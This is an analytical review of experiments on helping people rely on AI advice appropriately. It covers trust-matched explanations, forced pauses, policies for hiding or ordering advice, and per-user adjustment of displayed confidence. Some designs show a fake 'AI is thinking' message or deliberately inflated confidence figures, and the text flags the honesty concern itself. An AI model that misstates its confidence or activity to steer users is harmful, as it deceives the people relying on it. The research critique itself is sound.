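The method can fail when the network wrongly predicts what a person will do. One participant watched the AI get three images wrong in a row and stopped using it. Two images later, the network still predicted about a 96% chance that the person would choose the AI, with or without a cue. It therefore showed no cue, and the person didn't choose the AI, which would have been right. The network had probably learned that people usually trusted the AI on images with a blue background, and gave too little weight to the three errors this person had just seen.

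Unlike Okamura and Yamada's inequalities, Pred-RC also doesn't account for how good the person is at the task. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time on some images and the person 84%. Pred-RC's target would be for the person to use the AI on 60% of them, giving an overall accuracy of about 70%. The person would do better without the AI. This mattered little in the experiment because the AI's chance of success was usually close to 0% or 100%, but for many real decisions it is somewhere in between.

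### Explanations matched to trust ratings

Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after each of the 30 problems, instead of inferring it from their choices. After a rating below 5 out of 10, the next recommendation came with a supporting explanation, and after a rating above 8, it came with a counter-explanation. They chose these cut-offs because, in a preliminary study, under-reliance was highest at low ratings and over-reliance was highest at ratings of 9 and 10.

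Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for each synthetic patient. Each experimental group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The researchers recruited the doctors online and excluded any whose unaided accuracy was close to chance, in case they had lied about their qualifications.

GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the explanations in advance. A supporting explanation made a short case for the recommended answer. A counter-explanation kept the recommendation but gave one or two reasons for doubt. In one, GPT-4o wrote that acute laryngitis was probably right, but that pain around the tonsil might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis. It had instructions to write a convincing supporting explanation for every option, including wrong ones, so a good explanation was no evidence that the answer was right. People could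 benefit only by checking the reasoning against what they knew.

| Cue | Trust rating | Fall in the targeted error | Fall in both errors combined | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Below 5 | Under-reliance, 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | Above 8 | Over-reliance, 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The ranges cover laypeople with a calibrated assistant, laypeople with an overconfident one, and doctors with a calibrated one. The figures apply only to problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and their trust level triggered the cue. Most of the improvements from supporting explanations were statistically significant, and all of those from counter-explanations were. In at least one setting, counter-explanations reduced the combined errors by more than they reduced over-reliance, so people there must also have rejected less of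 the AI's good advice. This suggests they were thinking more carefully, since simple scepticism would have made them reject more of it.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested showing the explanations on every problem instead of tailoring them to the user's trust. Doctors were less accurate with constant supporting explanations than with none. Among laypeople using the calibrated assistant, constant supporting explanations increased under-reliance when trust was low. The researchers suspect people saw too many misleading explanations and stopped trusting them. Constant counter-explanations helped less than tailored ones, and with the overconfident assistant they left high-trust users worse off than no explanation did.

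In these results, tailored explanations worked better than constant ones, but they also appeared less often. Showing explanations on a random third of the problems, without tailoring, might have avoided the same fatigue. Testing this would require a group that sees explanations at random times, like the one in the Pred-RC study.

The way the researchers selected data creates another problem. They assigned people to groups at random, but the explanations could then change people's trust. If a supporting explanation restores someone's trust, that person's later answers drop out of the low-trust data, while the answers of people it failed to persuade stay in. The low-trust answers in the two groups may therefore come from different sorts of people. Comparing all disagreements, whatever the trust rating, avoids this problem. The tailored groups still did better in almost every such comparison,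 but by less, and the researchers did not test those differences for significance.

Some of the results are based on few people. When the researchers calculated a separate score for each person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust disagreements to count. The trends looked similar, but they provide little evidence of how much an individual doctor would benefit.

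In a further experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason used both kinds of explanation with the same people, choosing between them based on each person's latest rating. With a calibrated assistant, both laypeople and doctors were more accurate and made fewer combined errors than with either kind alone.

A later experiment replaced the simulated assistant with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, and tested it on the science questions with 30 people in each group. The model answered each question ten times. The system recommended the most common answer and showed the share of the ten answers that agreed with it as the confidence figure. It supported the recommendation with the reasoning from one of the agreeing answers, and its counter-explanation was the reasoning from an answer that disagreed, if there was one.

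When trust was low or high, accuracy rose from 58.4% without explanations to 67.8% with them. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. If these figures cover only questions on which the user and the AI disagreed, as in the earlier experiments, the gain over a whole session would be much smaller than nine percentage points. On two-option questions, a person who is right 67% of the time and an AI that is right 71% of the time will disagree on about 43 questions in 100, if their errors are independent. If trust were low or high on half of those 43 questions, overall accuracy would rise by about two points.

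### Pauses without explanations

Explanations slow people down as well as changing what they know. In the supporting-explanation experiment, participants had to wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before giving a final answer, so that they would read the text. This wait may account for some of the benefit.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested delays separately on the science questions with the calibrated assistant. High-trust users had to pause for ten seconds while the screen showed the recommendation and a request to consider it carefully. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, users saw a message saying that the AI was thinking for ten seconds before the recommendation appeared. The AI did no extra computation in that time, which raises a question of honesty for a later section. The message did little to improve accuracy or reduce the combined errors.

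The two delays differed in what users could examine, as well as in how much those users trusted the AI. During the forced pause, people could see the advice and look for mistakes, but they had nothing new to examine during the "thinking" message. The experiment did not include a pause after the advice for low-trust users, so its results don't show whether time to think would have helped them too.

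Forced pauses are a type of what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt quick acceptance to make people reason. These don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people low in need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that, in earlier research, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Limiting pauses to high-trust moments would reduce that frustration, although a doctor like Ames, whose trust is usually high, would still face them with most patients.

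### Tracking trust during a conversation

The designs so far deal with separate problems that have right answers. Ding and colleagues built the chatbot CRiDiT to do something similar in open-ended conversations about hiring, finance and law. It keeps running scores, from 0 to 1, for the AI's trustworthiness and the user's trust.

To score the AI, the program divides a total weight of 1 among three categories: trustworthy, untrustworthy and undecided. The score is the trustworthy weight plus half of the undecided weight. The starting weights are 0.85 trustworthy and 0.15 undecided, which give 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. The weights then change with new evidence, which in the study came from a hidden researcher who planted flaws in some of the chatbot's answers, corrected others and rated how much each event mattered.

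The user's score starts from a questionnaire and changes as the user accepts or rejects answers and rates them. If the user's score exceeds the AI's by more than a threshold, the program reports over-trust and advises the user to verify the output carefully. If the user's score is lower than the AI's by more than the same threshold, the program reports under-trust and tells the user that the system generally performs well. The threshold was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law, where the researchers wanted the system to be most sensitive. The researcher could also have the chatbot correct an answer or explain it further.

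Ding and colleagues logged 144 steps from 15 people. Every session began with the user classed as under-trusting the AI, because the questionnaires gave starting scores between 0.54 and 0.75, well below the AI's 0.925. This gap reflects differences between the two scales more than the users' attitudes. The difference was large enough to trigger a response on 103 of the 144 steps. This happened least often in the legal task, even though its threshold was lower.

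Some of the apparent over-trust was also due to timing. In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered the AI's score to 0.492 while the user's stayed at 0.876. The program recorded this large gap before the user had seen the flawed answer. At the next step, after the user had read it, their score dropped to 0.650.

The standard warnings had little visible effect. When one appeared alone while the user was over-trusting the AI, the user's score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. These warnings were general advice that people saw repeatedly, whereas the drone message followed a particular choice. The score might also miss a benefit, because it depends mostly on whether the user accepts the answer. Someone who read the warning, checked the answer properly and then accepted it could get the same score as someone who ignored the warning.

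The gap narrowed all six times the researcher corrected the chatbot's answer during over-trust, compared with one in four for additional explanations. However, a correction counts as evidence in the AI's favour, so it narrows the gap by raising the AI's score. The user's own score rose on three of the six occasions. Getting a better answer doesn't teach a person to notice bad ones. The researcher also chose when to step in, so the logs cannot show what caused the changes. Ding and colleagues present the logs as a test of the software and do not draw conclusions about users in general.

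### Ratings and feedback in real work

Srinivasan and Thomason's design has the best evidence of improving decisions. One obstacle to using it is that it needs users to rate their trust after every problem, and most workplaces don't collect such ratings. Attempts to infer trust were too inaccurate to replace them. Asking for ratings doesn't seem to have distorted the experiment, since a separate group that never gave any performed about the same.

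The cues may also depend on users getting immediate feedback on the right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason expect that people without feedback would still adjust their trust, based on their confidence in their own answers and a possibly mistaken view of their own skill. Low trust might then mean that the AI had often disagreed with an overconfident user, and the cut-offs of 5 and 8 might no longer identify when people make mistakes.

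The drone program and Pred-RC can work without the right answer to each task, but they need a good estimate of the AI's reliability in current conditions. The drone researchers could set that reliability themselves. A hospital would have to measure it for different kinds of patient. It would also have to measure each doctor's skill to apply Okamura and Yamada's inequalities.

The simulated assistant's errors in the experiments were also independent, so three mistakes in a row didn't help predict whether the next answer would be right. A user who lost trust after such a run was usually overreacting, and a supporting explanation was a reasonable response. Real errors often come in clusters. If Boyd has just seen the AI misread three elderly patients, the AI may be bad at diagnosing elderly patients, in which case Boyd would be right to doubt its answer about a fourth. A system that responded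 only to the drop in trust would still show an explanation supporting that answer.

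## Choosing how much AI help each person sees

Cues are meant to change how people use advice that stays on the screen. A system can also control whether and when people see the advice. It can show the advice with the question, show it only after the user has answered alone, or withhold it. Showing the advice with the question saves time, but it gives people less reason to think for themselves than having them answer first. Withholding the advice protects them from the AI's mistakes but also deprives them of its correct answers. A policy is a rule that picks one of these options for each person and question.

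### A policy for people who over-rely

Swaroop and colleagues wrote their policy for the alien-patient puzzles using data from the earlier study of time pressure. They divided the data into eight situations by whether the person was an overrelier, whether the AI was certain, and whether the puzzle was easy. For each situation, they chose the option that had produced the most accurate answers, or the quickest option if accuracy was similar.

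| User | AI certain, easy puzzle | AI certain, hard puzzle | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrelier | Advice first | Advice first | No advice |
| Anyone else | Advice after the user's own answer | Advice first | Advice first |

In this experiment, the AI was "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so once the policy began, overreliers never saw a wrong medicine recommended, though they still saw some valid but inferior ones. A real AI's uncertain answers are often right. If 60% of them are right, hiding them from someone who would have followed them all improves accuracy only if that person, working alone, would get more than 60% of those cases right.

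The experiment included 526 people. Everyone started with a random mix of the three options until they had answered two probe questions. The system then labelled each person's group and used one of four policies for the rest of the 20 minutes. Some people got the policy for their own group, and others got the policy for the opposite group. A third set saw advice first on every question, as in most decision aids, and a fourth stayed on the random mix.

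People scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for an inferior one and 0 for a wrong one. The results are each group's average score minus the AI's average of about 0.70.

| Policy after the probes | Overreliers | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the person's group | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| The other group's policy | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Advice first every time | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
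| Random mix | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Overreliers scored significantly higher with the tailored policy than with any of the others. They gained 0.06 over standard advice, equivalent to six more best answers per 100 puzzles. The differences in score between policies were not significant for everyone else, or for all users together (p = 0.11).

The tailored policy also slowed the people who did not over-rely. They took 51 seconds per puzzle, compared with 44 when advice always came first and 40 under the policy meant for overreliers. Those times work out to about 24, 27 and 30 puzzles in a 20-minute shift.

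### The cost of sorting people wrongly

The averages in the table give a rough idea of what happens when the system puts people in the wrong group. Suppose it has 1,000 users, half of them overreliers, and sorts 92% correctly, the accuracy the researchers reported for two probes. The other 80 people get the wrong policy. Assume 40 come from each group and each scores their group's average under that policy.

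The 40 overreliers each lose 0.06, a total of 2.4. The other 40 each gain 0.03, a total of 1.2, because their group scored higher under the overreliers' policy than under its own. The net loss is 1.2 across 1,000 people, or 0.0012 per person.

| Plan for 1,000 users | Overreliers | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first for everyone | −0.030 | +0.090 | +0.030 |
| Tailored, all sorted correctly | +0.030 | +0.050 | +0.040 |
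| Tailored, 92% sorted correctly | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.039 |
| Overreliers' policy for everyone | +0.030 | +0.080 | +0.055 |

The result depends on how many of the 80 people are overreliers. The average score would fall by 0.0048 if all of them were and rise by 0.0024 if none were. The experiment also sorted people with the same two probes, so its group averages already include some misplaced people. If 8% of each group were misplaced, correcting for this would increase the loss only from 0.0012 to about 0.0014.

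Sorting errors therefore lower the average score only slightly, partly because sorting adds so little. If the system sorted people by coin toss, the average would be 0.0325, still slightly above the score for showing everyone advice first. However, an overrelier placed in the wrong group loses the whole benefit.

By these figures, giving everyone the overreliers' policy works best, and it needs no probes or labels. It adapts to the question by hiding uncertain advice, but it treats Ames and Boyd alike. Its lead over perfect tailoring is only about one standard error, and in the researchers' smaller first experiment, people who did not over-rely scored higher under their own policy (0.03) than under the overreliers' policy (0.00). The two experiments do not establish that one policy for everyone is better, but they give little reason to think that sorting people improves on it.

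### How early tailoring changed people's habits

Swaroop and colleagues had not expected people who did not over-rely on the AI to work more slowly under the policy tailored to them. To find out why, they looked at how often these people followed inferior and wrong recommendations in the second half of the session. Someone who follows inferior recommendations but rejects wrong ones is probably checking that the AI's medicine works but not looking for a better one. Someone who rejects both is probably ignoring the AI, and someone who follows both is probably not checking its recommendations.

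In the first experiment, everyone saw the random mix for ten minutes before the policies began. After that, people who did not over-rely followed nearly 60% of inferior recommendations and 22% of wrong ones under every policy, and most seemed to have learned to check the recommendations.

In the second experiment, the policies began after about six minutes. People who stayed on the random mix still followed only 18% of wrong recommendations, but those who moved to the tailored policy followed 41%. The tailored group's habits also varied more. Some checked the advice, some ignored it and worked slowly, and some followed it even when it was wrong. The tailored policy depended on people checking uncertain advice, which many had apparently not yet learned to do.

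People who did not over-rely coped better with the overreliers' policy. That policy never showed them wrong advice, so they could follow the advice they saw and work quickly. They rated the AI's help significantly more useful than people in their group did under any other policy.

This analysis was exploratory, and other differences could explain part of the result. Under the tailored policy, wrong advice always came first, whereas the random mix sometimes showed it second. The two experiments also labelled people differently. One based the label on all the bad advice a person saw in ten minutes, and the other based it on two probes.

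If the effect is real, the system can make a label out of date by acting on it. This is hard to notice under the overreliers' policy, because once the system stops showing Ames wrong advice, it can't detect whether Ames has become more careful unless it adds more probes.

### Learning what helps each user

Swaroop and colleagues fixed their policies before the experiment began. Bhatt and colleagues' tool, Modiste, works out a policy for each new user during the session. It treats the choice of help as a contextual bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to decide when to play the one that has paid best so far and when to try the others. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets information before each turn, and the best machine depends on that information.

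In Modiste, the forms of help correspond to the machines, and the question is the information. Before each question, the program estimates how likely the user is to get it wrong with each form of help. One version finds similar questions the user has already answered with that form of help and calculates the share they got wrong. If Ames got one of five similar questions wrong with the AI's advice and three of five wrong alone, the estimates are 20% and 60%, so the program would normally show the advice. It also gives some extra weight to forms of help it has rarely tried, because its estimates for those are the least reliable. After Ames answers, the program records the result.

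Modiste is optimised only for accuracy and doesn't label anyone an overrelier. If Ames follows bad advice on a certain kind of question, Ames's error rate with advice on those questions goes up, and Modiste becomes less likely to show Ames advice on them. To make this adjustment, Modiste must receive the correct answer soon after each decision.

Bhatt and colleagues first tested the tool on simulated users modelled on 20 real people. It had a significant advantage only for users who needed different help on different kinds of question. On general-knowledge questions, the version that looks up similar questions brought these users to within 5 percentage points of their lowest possible error rate. A shared policy, which gave everyone the help chosen by a majority of ten other people's policies, left them 12 points above that rate.

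In the first test with real users, 30 people identified animals in pictures. Each picture came with no help, a model's prediction, or a summary of how other people had labelled it. The researchers had corrupted some of the pictures so that the model was more accurate for deer and cats, and the other people were more accurate for horses and frogs. Over the last ten of 100 pictures, participants made significantly fewer errors with the same version of Modiste than with any alternative, including the common policy.

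Each group in that test had only five people, and the corrupted pictures made the best help depend mainly on which animal was shown. A good common policy should therefore have done almost as well as a personal one. Modiste may have won because the common policy was poor, rather than because the five people needed different help.

The second test involved 50 people and questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. They answered alone or with the help of text-davinci-003, a now very old language model. People using Modiste did better than those working alone, but no better than those who always saw the model's answer. Mathematics was the model's weakest subject, and Modiste often learned to hide the model's mathematics answers from people who were good at the subject. Current models are much better at mathematics, so fewer people would now benefit from having those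 answers hidden.

### Accuracy now or learning for later

Modiste starts with no information about a new user, so its first choices are mostly guesses. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues avoided this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by learning policies from other people's data beforehand. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which action works best in each situation. Harvard SEAS described their system in 2026.

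The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and health problems. The researchers first collected data from 142 people, randomly giving them no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

The program takes account of five things:

- whether the user's need for cognition is high or low
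- which of four topics the question tests, such as safety or exercise goals
- whether the AI's recommendation is right
- how well the user has done on that topic so far
- how well the user did on three questions at the start, without help

Together, these give 64 possible situations. The reward for each choice of help is r = (1 − λ)p + λd, where p is 1 if the user gets the current question right, and d is 1 if they later get a question on the same topic right without help. The researchers set λ to 0 for a policy that maximised accuracy, 1 for one that maximised learning, and 0.5 for one that combined the two goals.

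The accuracy policy also did not account for any effect on later questions, so it was essentially a table of what had worked best in each situation. With 64 situations and four kinds of help, the table needed 256 estimates. The 142 people made 24 decisions each, so each estimate was based on an average of about 13 decisions, which is very few for choosing between kinds of help.

In both experiments, people using the accuracy policy were nevertheless significantly more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first, with 316 participants, people high in need for cognition got 75% right with the policy, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people working alone. In the second, with 964 participants, people low in need for cognition got 77% right with the policy, compared with 73% for the AI.

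Learning was harder to improve. The researchers measured it with questions that people answered without help at the end. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition scored higher after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy, but not significantly higher than people who had always seen recommendations and explanations. In the second experiment, learning did not differ significantly across the policies as a whole. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be because people practised with help on 15 questions instead of 21.

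A separate comparison in the second experiment suggests that people can learn more without relying less on wrong AI advice. People low in need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, but they also over-relied more. When the AI was wrong, its explanations gave true but unhelpful facts about exercise. People may have thought about these facts, learned from them and still chosen the wrong set.

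The accuracy results need a large qualification because the program had information about when the AI was wrong, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Since there were only two options, the program could have recommended the other one whenever the AI was wrong and been right every time. A real system would have only a confidence figure, so it would sometimes hide correct advice and show wrong advice.

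We also can't tell how much the tailoring to personality contributed to the improvement, because no group in either experiment used a policy that adapted to the question but ignored the person. The accuracy policies for people high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly. Both usually gave help when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong. One difference was that the policy for people low in need for cognition sometimes offered the button when the AI was wrong. In the original data, these people had pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it to them was almost like giving no advice.

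### Tailoring to skill

A person's skill may predict when they need advice better than their reliance does. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated each person's chance of being right on a particular case and compared it with the AI's. Their AI was a real prediction model, so its confidence was only a probability, and the system had no advance information about which recommendations were wrong.

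Participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. The program used these answers to work out the rules the person seemed to be following, which the person could then correct. For each new case, the program applied the rules to similar past cases with known answers and calculated how often the result was right, giving more weight to the most similar cases.

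The researchers tested three ways of using the estimates, with 289 people in five groups. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice with estimates for both the AI and the person | 75.8% |
| Advice first if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise after the person's own answer | 76.7% |
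| An explanation every time, with the recommendation only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Changing the order of the advice was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). The other two designs fell just short of significance (p = 0.078 for each). People improved mainly by agreeing less often with wrong recommendations. But when the estimates favoured the person and the AI was also right, people who could not see its recommendation did worse than those in the other two tailored groups.

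Tailoring to skill and tailoring to reliance can lead to opposite choices. The trainee from earlier, who always follows a much more accurate AI, would count as an overrelier under Swaroop and colleagues' policy and would not see the AI's uncertain advice. If that advice is right 75% of the time and the trainee alone gets 60% of those patients right, hiding it lowers the trainee's accuracy on them by 15 percentage points. A system that compared the trainee's skill with the AI's would therefore show the advice.

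The two approaches also treat Boyd differently. Boyd rejects almost all advice, including the probes, so the reliance policy would usually show Boyd the advice first. If Boyd is more accurate than the AI on a case, Ma and colleagues' system would ask for Boyd's own answer before showing the advice. However, their system needs past cases with known answers, and it needs doctors to describe their reasoning as a set of rules, which a doctor may be unable to do.

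Ma and colleagues did not include a group that always answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether choosing the order by skill is better than having everyone answer first.

### Tailoring to self-confidence

Cau and Spano (2025) did include that comparison in *Beyond Awareness*, which tailored advice to people's confidence in their own answers. They used the same kind of income question. People first answered 20 questions alone and rated how sure they were of each answer. The program labelled each person well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy, and otherwise overconfident or underconfident.

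Twenty questions are too few for such a narrow band. Suppose someone's average confidence is 62% and they would also be right 62% of the time in the long run. They would be labeled correctly only if they got 12 or 13 of the 20 questions right, which would happen about a third of the time.

The program chose a policy based on these labels and how the person's accuracy and confidence compared with the AI's. Most of the overconfident people saw the AI's advice before answering when the AI was confident, and after answering when it was not. Cau and Spano expected people to accept confident advice more readily if they saw it first, and hoped that disagreement from a less confident AI would make people less sure of themselves. For some well-calibrated people, the system chose between the person's answer and the AI's by taking the one with higher confidence.

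The main experiment had 159 participants in three equal groups. Those without AI got 60.4% of the questions right, those with tailored advice got 67.1%, and those who always saw advice after their own answer got 70.3%. Both kinds of advice were significantly better than none, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.20). People's confidence also matched their accuracy significantly better when advice always came second than when they had no AI, but tailored advice did not significantly improve this match. Cau and Spano think people who always saw advice second did well largely by copying the AI's answers and confidence, rather than by judging its advice more carefully. Overconfident people in that group agreed with the AI 88% of the time.

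The experiment provides little evidence about tailoring itself, because 46 of the 53 people in the tailored group were overconfident in the same way and had the same policy. For them, the system changed when it showed the advice according to the AI's confidence, so it adapted to the question rather than to the person. Cau and Spano expect more people to be underconfident on harder tasks, so an experiment with a harder task would give the system more differences between users to respond to.

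## Changing the confidence figure for one person

The designs described so far change what appears around the AI's confidence figure, or whether people see the advice at all. A more direct correction would change the figure itself, so that a person who always reads too much or too little into it still ends up with the right belief. Most evidence about altered figures comes from applying the same adjustment to everyone.

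### One adjustment for everyone

In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues suggested that deliberately miscalibrated confidence figures might lead to better decisions, because people misread even calibrated ones. They collected answers from 246 people on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities in photographs, spotting sarcasm in online comments and guessing people's income from census details. Each task had 32 questions with two options. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's marker on the same scale, and could then move their own. The "AI" answer was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time.

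People moved their marker only about half the time, so the researchers used one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response and a second to predict how far they would move if they did. Both networks used the person's first answer, the advice and personal details such as age and education. The researchers could then estimate how people would respond to an altered figure without testing every alteration on people.

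They considered alterations of one form, which is easiest to write in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, has log-odds of 1.39. If A is the log-odds of the AI's confidence in its recommended answer, then:

displayed log-odds = αA + β

α stretches or shrinks the differences between figures, and β adds a fixed boost. With α = 1 and β = 0, the figure stays the same. Raising β to 1 turns 60% into 80% and 80% into 92%. The researchers chose the α and β that gave the best predicted final answers. The chosen β was large, so the displayed confidence was fairly high even when the AI was close to undecided.

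They then recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and randomly gave each person the original or the adjusted figures. On nearly all the tasks, people who saw the adjusted figures improved more in accuracy and in confidence in the right answer. In a repeat with people in the UK, final accuracy with the adjusted figures was 8.5 percentage points higher on the paintings task and 1.7 points higher on the cities task. The improvement in accuracy was significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

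The US gains were largest for paintings and cities, where the AI was most accurate. On paintings, the AI was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right about five times as often as the person when they disagreed, so almost anything that made people follow it more would help. On the census task, where the AI was right 78% of the time and people 70%, it would be right only about 1.5 times as often as the person in disagreements.

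A smaller experiment on the paintings supports this explanation. Two of its groups saw the AI's marker at the same distance from the midpoint on every question, so the marker gave them no information about which answers were more likely to be right.

| Confidence shown | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain, averaged over levels of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
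| Adjusted figures | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always high | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |
| Always moderate | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |

The groups started with different accuracy, so the last column compares people who gave similar first answers. By that measure, the constant high figure did as well as the fitted one. The groups are small, but the result suggests that people gained mainly by deferring more to a much better adviser rather than understanding its confidence better. Boyd, who is more accurate than the AI, might do worse with the same boost.

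Vodrahalli and colleagues said their method was not ready for practical use and agreed that the adjusted figures could mislead people, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Later experiments with altered confidence

Other researchers have found that exaggerated confidence can do harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people adopted an overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for a well-calibrated one. Their rate of relying on wrong advice was also higher, at 41% compared with 28%. Only about a quarter of them noticed that the AI's confidence was too high. As in the 2022 study, higher confidence figures made people follow the AI more, but here they also followed much more bad advice.

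In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) present their results as a warning against deliberately distorting an AI's stated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. A simulated AI answered half of them correctly and described its confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers called its confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated on the seven where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Its confidence on the other five was medium.

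People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the calibrated advice and by 2 after the miscalibrated advice. A rough conversion of the published odds ratios suggests that people who started with the right answer gave it up about one time in three when wrong advice came with high confidence, and one time in seven when it came with low confidence. People who started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice about 40% of the time when its confidence was high and 80% when it was low.

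These figures show how strongly a confidence label can affect people, but the experiment did not test the kind of adjustment that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, which keeps the AI's answers in the same order of confidence. Fregosi and colleagues deliberately used misleading confidence labels on seven puzzles for their "miscalibrated" advice. The experiment also paired the two kinds of advice with different puzzles, in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

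Calibration doesn't always make a difference either. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated.

A different kind of adjustment comes from prospect theory, the account of risky choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried to cancel this distortion. They used a standard formula for how large a probability p seems to people:

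w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A γ of 1 means no distortion. The researchers used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an earlier international survey. With that value, people perceive a displayed 91% as about 80%, so an exact correction would show a calibrated 80% as about 91%. The researchers used a simpler approximation, which gives 94%.

The correction was tested on 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and on 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw one of five kinds of confidence figure. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the model's predictions significantly more closely when the calibrated figures had been corrected than when they had not. People's stated trust in the model did not differ significantly between these two conditions.

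This evidence is limited because the researchers measured how closely people followed the predictions, not whether they made better decisions. The correction also pushes figures towards 0% and 100%, and a wider spread of figures can increase a correlation even if people respond to each percentage point as before. Nizri and colleagues used one γ for everyone and left adjusting it to users' preferences for future work.

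### Dividing by the user's response slope

A correction for one person needs an estimate of how that person responds to the figure. The simplest is a single number k, the user's response slope, which measures how strongly their belief moves with the displayed confidence. Writing L(p) for the log-odds of p, the assumption is:

L(user's belief) = k × L(displayed confidence)

The user's belief here is the probability they end up giving to the AI's answer being right. Someone with a k of 1 takes the figure at face value. Someone with a higher k reads too much into it, and someone with a lower k reads too little. For the user's belief to match the AI's calibrated confidence, k × L(displayed confidence) must equal L(AI's confidence). Dividing both sides by k gives the figure to show:

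L(displayed confidence) = L(AI's confidence) / k

This is the 2022 formula with α = 1/k and β = 0, fitted to one person instead of a crowd.

Suppose the AI is 80% sure of a diagnosis, Ames has a k of 1.5 and Boyd has a k of 0.6. The log-odds of 80% are 1.386. For Ames, the system divides this by 1.5 to get 0.924, which is odds of about 2.5 to 1, or 72%. For Boyd, it divides by 0.6 to get 2.310, which is odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%.

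| User | Estimated k | Belief if shown 80% | Figure after correction | Belief if the estimate is right | Belief if k is really 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1.5 | 89% | 72% | 80% | 72% |
| Boyd | 0.6 | 70% | 91% | 80% | 91% |

If both estimates are right, the two doctors see figures 19 points apart and reach the same correct belief.

### When the estimate is wrong

The last column of the table shows what happens if both estimates are wrong and each doctor takes the figure at face value. Without the correction, both would have believed the true figure, 80%. With it, Boyd believes 91% and so expects the AI to be wrong about one time in eleven, when it is wrong one time in five. Ames believes 72% and may reject good advice.

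For Boyd, a mistaken correction does about as much harm as a correct one does good. If Boyd's k is 0.6, leaving the figure at 80% makes Boyd's belief 10 percentage points too low. If k is 1, showing 91% makes it 11 points too high. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the program should choose 91% over 80% only if the probability that k is 0.6 rather than 1 is at least 53%. A compromise of 85% is safer, because Boyd would then believe 74% if k is 0.6 and 85% if it is 1, an error of about 5 or 6 points either way.

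A precise correction also needs a precise estimate of k. Suppose Boyd sees 20 figures spread between 60% and 95% and reports a belief after each. If these reports typically differ from Boyd's usual response by about one unit of log-odds, a report that should be 80% could easily come out as 60% or 92%. An estimate of 0.6 for k would then have a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.84. Since the formula divides by k, the right figure to show for an 80% diagnosis could be from 84% to 98%. Most workplace systems record only whether people accept the advice. Acceptance is less informative about k, and it also depends on what people thought of the case beforehand.

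A single slope may also describe people's responses poorly. In the 2022 data, people often ignored the advice completely. Suppose Boyd ignores half of the figures and takes the other half at face value. A program might estimate an average k of 0.5 and show 80% as 94%. The change would have no effect when Boyd ignored the figure, and would make Boyd overconfident in the AI whenever Boyd used it.

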